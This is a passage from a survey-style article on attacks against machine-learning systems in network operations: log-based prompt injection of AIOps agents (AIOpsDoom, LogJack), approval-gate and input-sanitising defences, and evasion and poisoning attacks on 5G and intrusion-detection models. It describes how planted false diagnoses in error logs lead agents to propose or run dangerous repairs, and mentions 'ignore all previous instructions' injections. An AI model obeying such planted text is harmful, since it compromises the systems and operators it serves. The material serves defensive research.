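The approval gate treats the model's output as a proposal. It allows a configuration change only if a separate record shows that someone approved the change, that the maintenance window is open, and that the tool, device and configuration text match the approved ones. The record must also contain a change number. A forged approval in a ticket has no effect because the gate never reads the ticket. Shayoni and colleagues are less clear about which rule stopped the unsafe requests for the network's layout.

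When the gate blocks a proposal, it substitutes a harmless action, with fetching logs as the first option. These substitutions explain the gate's high score for usefulness. Without a defence, the models chose a useful action in 40 of the 240 trials and an unsafe one in 198. Replacing all 198 unsafe actions with ones that count as useful brings the useful total to 238, or 99.17%. An agent that always fetched the logs might have scored about as well on the attacks.

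### What zero failures in 240 trials means

A sample with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Shayoni and colleagues use the Wilson interval, whose upper limit for an observed failure rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}+z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. When $\hat p=0$, the square root becomes $z/2n$ and the formula reduces to

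$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{3.84}{240+3.84}=1.58\%.$$

If the gate's true failure rate were 1.58%, all 240 independent trials would pass about 2% of the time, since $0.9842^{240}\approx0.022$.

The 240 trials were not fully independent, because the same 80 attacks went to three models. Counting only the 80 attacks raises the limit to 4.6%. The gate is a fixed rule and none of the attacks came with a valid approval record, so only a programming error could have let an unapproved change through. Shayoni and colleagues checked for such errors with 90 records that had wrong or missing details, and the gate blocked them all. Neither limit covers the main risk, which is that real approval records may be wrong, out of date or forged. An operator needs to know how often this happens, but the benchmark assumes that it never does.

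### Why blocking every change is not enough

The block on all configuration changes performed well against the attacks, with 5% unsafe actions, but it also stopped all 30 trials with a genuine, approved change. The approval gate allowed all 30. An operator could not use an agent that blocks every change to install a security update or repair a faulty route.

The block also missed 12 unsafe actions, all of them requests for the network's layout, because it covers only one tool. The second-pass judge might reject genuine changes, because it does not see the approval records and so cannot tell an approved change from an unapproved one. Shayoni and colleagues did not test it on the genuine changes.

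The 82.50% for undefended agents applies to small, older models that struggled with the tools. Across all scenarios, the software had to correct the format of 77% of the undefended models' outputs before scoring them, and real equipment might have rejected some of those calls. The attacks were scripted and did not adapt to the defences. Each trial ended after one tool call, so a model could not check a claim before acting on it, and a harmless call could not return a second malicious text.

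### False evidence in error logs

NetInjectBench gives the agent the malicious text directly. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outsider could get such text to the agent ("AIOps" stands for AI for IT operations). The attacker can use a public website like any other visitor, but has no privileged access and knows nothing about the agent behind it.

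The attacker sends requests meant to fail, because applications log errors in detail. If a site logs the name of an account it cannot find, the log will contain whatever the attacker entered as the name. A tool called AIOpsDoom automates this. The failed requests can also set off an alert, which starts the agent's investigation.

The planted text contains a false explanation for the errors that the attacker has just caused and a matching repair, rather than a direct command to the agent. The repair might install software from the attacker's source, return a program to a version with a known flaw, or turn off encryption for an internal check. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking because it offers the agent an easy way to complete its task.

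They tested all 36 combinations of three web applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, running each combination five times. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials, averaging 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. The attack was least successful, at 82%, against a hotel-booking application that recorded only the web addresses of requests, because encoding those addresses garbled the attacker's text.

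Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten conventional injections, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions, in the setting that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded, and the agent recognised more than half of the attempts as malicious. Microsoft's and Meta's detectors found none of the texts planted in the new attack, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, found 15%.

The 90% figure measures how often the agent proposed what the attacker wanted, not how often a system was compromised. Another language model judged whether the proposals matched, and a manual check of 20 trials found no mistakes. The applications had no faults of their own, whereas an agent investigating a real breakdown might find better evidence for the true cause than for the attacker's false explanation. The tests used web services running in a cloud, and the result may not apply to routers or base stations,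 whose logs contain less text from outsiders.

### Removing outsiders' text

The defence, AIOpsShield, keeps outsiders' text away from the agent. Before deployment, it sends a marker string through every input it can find, then searches the logs, measurements and request records for that string to learn which fields an outsider can fill. When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same content always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect that one user caused many errors.

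None of the attacks succeeded when Pasquini and colleagues repeated them with this defence. The agent also solved ordinary faults in 17 of 36 runs, compared with 18 without the defence. But the 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database user. If unusual user input caused a fault, hiding that input could remove the evidence the agent needed.

AIOpsShield protects only the fields found during setup, not other sources that an attacker might poison. It would be hard to extend to tickets, where the user's words are the information. An approval gate could still stop a harmful change that began with a ticket, but only if the approver is not also deceived. In the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the server software. An engineer who read such a report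 might approve the repair, though neither study tested this.

Later work has mostly accepted the finding. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) classed the technique as an input integrity attack, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to. Bilal and colleagues suggest checking whether logs, measurements and request records agree before trusting a diagnosis. This check might not have caught the attack, which falsified only the supposed cause of the errors, because the errors themselves were real and would appear in all three sources.

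At least one commercial product had a similar weakness. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how a crafted request could place instructions in the logs that Google's Gemini Cloud Assist analyses. SecurityWeek reports that the assistant encountered these instructions when a user asked it to explain the log. Google has since fixed the flaw. Language models that sort security alerts also read logs, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests whether planted text can make them dismiss an attack.

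### Tests on newer models

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) put 32 malicious texts into cloud logs and similar records and gave each one to eight models five times in April 2026. The agents could issue commands to fix problems, but the test software intercepted them. The last column shows how often a model tried something dangerous when given ten harmless records.

| Model | Planted command, % | Any dangerous command, % | Dangerous command without attack, % |
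|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written, but the attack seems to have influenced it, since it tried other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials and never did so when the records were harmless. Telling the agents to report their findings without fixing anything cut the rate at which they ran planted commands below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran them in 30% of trials. Microsoft's filter flagged one of the 32 texts and Google's flagged none, although both flagged the same texts when they appeared outside a log.

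Studies published in October and November 2026 tested other kinds of agent, and their results varied widely. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), indirect injections succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases against GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra when they controlled a robot arm. *INFUSE* (2026) found an average success rate of 19.6% across many models, including older ones such as GPT-4o-mini. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer in that study.

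How well the planted text fits the task may explain part of this variation. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared fixed, unrelated instructions with wrong answers close to what the user asked for. On general office-style tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unrelated instructions in 0.8% of first attempts and the wrong answers in 13.7%. Claude Opus 5's rates were 0.7% and 3.4%. Pasquini and colleagues saw the same pattern in older models, which rejected overt commands but accepted a false diagnosis.

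## Threat models: who could carry out these attacks

The attackers in the studies described so far range from a website visitor who enters a false account name, as anyone could, to the rare person who knows every parameter of a model deep inside an operator's network. *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker near the weak end of this range, who has a 5G subscription and a phone but no access to the network's equipment.

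### A customer as the attacker

A "myopic" attacker has full control of a phone, including its operating system and radio hardware, but sees nothing beyond it. The attacker wants to harm the company that runs the network. The attacker does not know which model the network uses or how the operator trained it, but can learn from technical reports and scientific papers which features such a model probably relies on.

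Let $x$ be the data that the phone sends and $F_x$ the features that the network computes from it. The attacker looks for a change $\epsilon$ in the phone's behaviour that makes the model $M$ give a different answer:

$$M(F_{x+\epsilon})\neq M(F_x).$$

The change happens before the network computes the features, so this is a traffic-space attack. The model's output then goes to a network function, such as the one that assigns slices, which combines it with other information about the state of the network. The attacker sees only the quality of the phone's own connection, which also depends on everyone else's traffic. The myopic attacker therefore has to guess, without even the feedback NetMasquerade received on whether each probe got through.

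Guessing which features a model uses is also imprecise. One of the tested models uses 13 features of a flow. The attacker correctly expects these to include addresses, ports, duration, packets and bytes, but can deliberately change only the packets and bytes. Padding the packets also changes features the attacker did not target, such as the flow's duration and the number of bytes that come back.

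Such a weak attacker can still do harm because 5G operators pay penalties when they miss the quality of service they promised. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any loss of quality, even on the attacker's own phone, could be grounds for a complaint to the regulator. The attacker can also add more phones at little cost, since a device usually needs only a valid subscription to join the network. Several telecommunication companies told the researchers that the risk was real. Nobody has estimated the penalties, though, and an operator could probably contest the complaint if its records showed that the customer's phone had sent false measurements.

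### Six tests

No 5G equipment with built-in machine learning was available for research, so Apruzzese and colleagues rebuilt six published models from public datasets. They applied each attack to the raw data, then used the feature extractor to compute the models' inputs from the altered data.

| Model's task | What the attacker does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate active from background traffic, for slicing | Pads the packets of six devices | Strong for three of the devices, slight for the other three |
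| Predict channel quality from other measurements | Changes the reported signal strength, or sends more packets or bytes | Clear loss of accuracy from signal strength, none from packets or bytes alone |
| Predict channel quality from past reports | Sends one false report a minute | Errors build up over ten minutes |
| Recognise modulation | Disturbs 25 to 100 of the signal's 256 values at random | Both tested models fail when the disturbance is strong |
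| Allocate transmit power | Reports a false position for one device | Other devices in the same cell lose 3–20% of their spectral efficiency |
| Assign slices from the network's own settings | Changes the hour and day of use | None |

Spectral efficiency is the data rate a network achieves with a given amount of spectrum. In that test, four base stations served 20 devices, and the attacker made a phone appear to move away from its station. The model gave the phone more power, which raised the phone's spectral efficiency by about 3% and lowered its neighbours' efficiency. In an earlier white-box attack on the same model, spectral efficiency fell by up to 60%, but that attacker controlled the positions of all 20 devices.

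The power-allocation model gave the right answer for the positions it received, but those positions were false. Apruzzese and colleagues present this as an intriguing property of their threat model, but it also makes the attack an ordinary false report, like those a malicious Open RAN app could write. Checking the reported positions would stop it, though they warn that such checks are expensive and slow the network down. The false channel reports are similar, but they mainly harm the attacker's own phone, because each phone's predictions came from its own model.

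Every attack on the sixth model failed because the model relies on values that only the operator can set, such as the permitted packet delay. Choosing features this way also worked in the second test, where removing the attacked features stopped every attack and hardly reduced accuracy. However, the operator has to guess correctly which features an attacker will use.

Apruzzese and colleagues tried poisoning only on the first model. The six devices made up about 5% of the computers in the data, which was recorded on a university campus in 2013. An operator retrains such a model regularly, so the devices' padded traffic would end up in its training data. The model's accuracy for the whole network began to fall once at least half of the six devices' training flows were padded. Defensive distillation did not help. The researchers report that it slightly raised accuracy on ordinary traffic, but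 their figures would put that accuracy above 100%, so they may have inverted the ratio.

### What other studies assume

*Wild Networks* lists 17 earlier papers on attacking models in 5G networks. Nine test both white-box and black-box attackers, four test only white-box attackers, and four test only black-box attackers. Thirteen place some limit on the changes the attacker can make, seven test a defence, and ten use public data.

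A black-box attack is not necessarily realistic. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns from a model's outputs must be able to see them, which in a mobile network usually requires access to the operator's equipment. An attacker without that access would need to be certain that the service a phone receives reflects only the model's output.

*Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) reviews 61 studies selected from a search of five databases. Of the first eleven attacks it describes, six used NSL-KDD or the 1999 competition data it was derived from, and four used CICIDS2017, including two that used both. Results on these attacks therefore depend heavily on a few traffic recordings, one of them more than 20 years old when the review appeared.

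In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) say that most research on attacking intrusion detectors also uses feature-space attacks, which alter features instead of packets, but they give no figure. For a 2026 version of the paper, they searched the literature from 2022 onwards to see whether attacks had become more realistic, and concluded that practical threat models were still rare.

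The same tendencies appear in research on adversarial attacks in general. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined all 88 papers on the subject published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these papers, 89% experimented only on neural networks, 63% dealt with images and 80% used benchmark data. Network detectors, by contrast, often consist of decision trees.

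### The claim that real attackers guess

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", some of whose authors work at Meta and Norton, argues for the claim in its title by looking at cost. An attacker picks the cheapest method that works, and a company defends itself against the attacks it expects. The paper cites a discussion in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that computing an adversarial example is cheap, but that it is expensive to build a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common trace.

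A model is also only one part of a larger system. In an intrusion detection system, traffic that matches the signature of a known attack may never reach the model. At Facebook, a spammer must pass several layers of checks. The first layers stop attacks that rely on many attempts, and few messages reach the deep-learning layer. The sender learns the outcome late or not at all. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems invisible to their users and count network management among them.

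The researchers' direct evidence comes from a phishing detector in commercial use. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The researchers examined these pages for signs of adversarial methods. Most were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers looked more closely at some of the others, they found tricks that had been common for decades.

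This sample could easily have missed the attacks the researchers were looking for, because it contained only pages close to the detector's decision boundary. A carefully computed page could have landed far on the harmless side, where the detector would have confidently accepted it and no expert would have looked at it.

In a public contest to evade another phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an algorithm. The winning team was the last to submit and the third-placed team the first. Research papers usually measure an attack's effort in queries, which leaves out the time people spend on it. None of the 88 papers counted that time, and only three gave any cost in money.

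In their conference slides, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) turned their paper's title into a question and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues share this general view. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, they compare the six most studied attacks with how companies use AI, and note that researchers often test a model alone, although in practice it is one step in a longer process.

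### Three routes past an intrusion detector

elShehaby and Matrawy apply this criticism to network intrusion detection. They draw the attack as a tree, with evasion at the top and the conditions for it underneath. One branch is for attackers who alter features, and it requires access to the detector's internal data. The other is for attackers who alter packets, who have to respect the constraints on real traffic and still know which features the detector computes. Someone with enough control over a detector to query it freely, the two researchers add, could find a way through by trial and error and would not need gradients.

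Two of their objections go too far. They argue that intrusion detectors give outsiders no feedback. That is true of detectors that only alert staff, but NetMasquerade got feedback from detectors that block traffic. They also repeat an earlier survey's criticism that packet-level attacks lack evidence that the altered traffic still does harm, but Han and colleagues had shown in 2020 that their altered botnet scan still found every open device.

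elShehaby and Matrawy do accept three routes as potentially practical, and name a published attack for each:

- Blind changes need no knowledge of the detector. In a 2024 attack, infected computers inside an organisation added 1 to 100 random bytes to their packets. This is cheap, but it can backfire and make the traffic easier to detect, and the attacker would never know.
- Side channels are indirect signs of what a detector is doing, such as response times, dropped packets and the use of processor and memory. A 2025 attack used them in place of the detector's answers. They vary with the load on the network, and watching them takes a long time. An outsider would also have trouble measuring a detector's processor use in the first place.
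- Surrogate models need training data like the target's. A 2023 attack on botnet detectors changed only the duration, packet count and byte count of flows, all of which a botnet can control. But it assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data, which would be hard to collect by listening in on infected computers.

### A detector that changes every day

Most studies attack a model that never changes, but operators retrain theirs as traffic changes. elShehaby and Matrawy tested how retraining affects an attacker whose knowledge is out of date. They trained three detectors on a dataset of simulated company traffic from 2018 and retrained them daily on a random sample of all the traffic so far, without adversarial examples. The attacker had white-box access on one day and could edit features directly. The table shows the percentage of malicious flows detected when the attack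 used projected gradient descent.

| Detector | Before the attack | Attack on the same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100 | 50.1 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| Convolutional network | 100 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Support vector machine | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

One day of retraining undid most of the damage, but the neural network still missed about one malicious flow in ten, and slightly more on the second day.

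The convolutional network was never easy to evade. Its accuracy fell to 58.4% on the first day, but it still detected 92% of the malicious flows. Assuming equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, most of the errors were false alarms. The researchers had also altered the benign flows, and the network wrongly flagged about three quarters of them. An attacker trying to evade a detector would have no reason to alter other people's harmless traffic, and usually could not.

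The support vector machine's complete recovery is harder to believe. After one day, all its scores returned to exactly their original values under each of three attack methods. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so it would be odd for a day's retraining on partly the same data to remove the effect entirely. This particular setup may have caused the recovery.

elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that retraining does nothing against blind changes, because those changes don't depend on the model. Retraining can also help an attacker. The myopic phone owner's poisoning attack works only because the operator keeps adding customers' recent traffic to the training data.

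### The case for testing the worst case

Researchers who compute gradients usually argue that a system should not depend on attackers staying ignorant of how it works. They add that more capable attackers may target these models later. Apruzzese and colleagues also report both arguments. An operator that tests its own detector has the gradients anyway, as the developers of PANTS assumed.

An attacker without gradients could find the same weakness as a tester who has them, but would need more attempts. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses the gradient to find the bytes that matter most and then tries changes there. An attacker without gradients could instead make random changes, keep the best one and repeat.

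Random changes to traffic can be enough to evade a detector. Alatwi and Morisset describe a test of three detectors on botnet traffic in which the attacker only added random amounts to the duration, the number of bytes and the number of packets. The share of malicious flows detected fell from 93–97% to 31–34%. Training on altered examples raised it to 49–60%, and removing the three features before training raised it to 76–89%. An operator who had used a gradient to find this weakness could have removed the features before anyone exploited it.

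The reply is weaker when the test allows changes that no real traffic could produce. Alatwi and Morisset also describe FlowMerge, an attack that combines a malicious flow with one from another class so that the result stays realistic. Adversarial training made the detector more robust against standard gradient attacks but did not protect it against FlowMerge. An operator who had tested only the standard attacks would have adopted adversarial training and remained exposed to a more realistic attack.

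The critics' main practical complaint is that defences require too many resources. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little in intrusion detection to justify the resources they use. elShehaby and Matrawy also think that unrealistic attacks have led to defences that real detectors may not need.

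### What official lists of threats contain

Operators cannot test for every threat, so they need to know which are likely. Some official schemes only classify attacks. NIST, for instance, defines three levels of attacker knowledge but does not estimate how common attackers are at each level.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a list of real-world cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks described as real, most of them from that list, and identified those that posed little risk. Some would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. Others were tests that academics ran without malice on systems in use, and it was unclear who else would want to carry out those attacks.

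The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the Open RAN specifications, rates both the severity and the likelihood of each threat. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, published in 2026, compares its threat list with a collection of 35 research papers. One threat can affect several parts of the network, so the numbers in the table overlap.

| Part of the network | Threats listed | Papers with experiments |
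|---|---|---|
| Fast controller | 77 | 25 |
| Slow controller | 75 | 1 |
| Cloud platform that runs the software | 72 | 0 |
| Management system | 48 | 0 |
| Distributed unit | 47 | 1 |
| Radio unit | 43 | 1 |
| Central unit | 34 | 1 |
| Link between radio and distributed units | 22 | 4 |
| E2 link | 2 | 6 |

Researchers have concentrated on the fast controller and its apps, partly because free software for building one is easy to get. A realistic cloud platform or management system costs far more to set up. The number of demonstrated attacks on a component is therefore a poor measure of the danger to it. The collection is also incomplete, since it lists no experiment on the Y1 interface, although Ganiyu and colleagues had used Y1 to guide a jammer in 2025.

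Threats can also be missing from both lists when two organizations share responsibility for a network. The O-RAN Alliance lists no threats for the E1 and F1 links inside a base station, which are mainly the responsibility of 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards.

The likelihood ratings help identify attacks that only a powerful attacker would attempt. A search for threats to availability with high severity and low likelihood found four for the distributed unit, four for the radio unit and two for each controller. The threats to the distributed and radio units included tampering with the clock signals that keep the equipment synchronised. But because so few attacks are on record, likelihood ratings must rest mainly on expert judgement.

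The paper advises academics to stop repeating adversarial-example studies and to look at the rest of the network. Its data on software flaws support this advice. It credits research papers with finding 20 publicly registered flaws (23 in another passage). Fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs, uncovered 18 of the 20. Memory-handling errors made up about half of the weaknesses behind the flaws the paper analysed.

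### Attacks on networks in operation

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and misuse, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. Their search covered all uses of AI, not only networks. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense* repeated that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

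The study of a production malware detector and the flaw Tenable found in Google's cloud assistant show that commercial systems in use can have such weaknesses. Researchers found both, so neither is evidence that criminals or states use these methods.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no attacks happen. A successful evasion raises no alarm, and a victim who later discovers the intrusion may learn that the detector missed it but not why. A slow cell or a badly assigned slice looks like an ordinary fault. Operators also keep system details confidential. If each attack had a 1% chance of being noticed, recognised for what it was and published, the probability of no public report after 100 attacks would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

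There may also have been little to attack in mobile networks, because the kind of 5G network meant to rely on machine learning was only starting to appear when *Wild Networks* came out in 2022. Intrusion detectors have used machine learning for longer, so the lack of reported attacks on them is somewhat more informative.

Operators could look for better evidence in their own records by using a model like Alatawi's, which identifies the method used to alter a flow record, on traffic that a detector had missed. The model could detect signs of known methods, but probably not an attacker's lucky guess.
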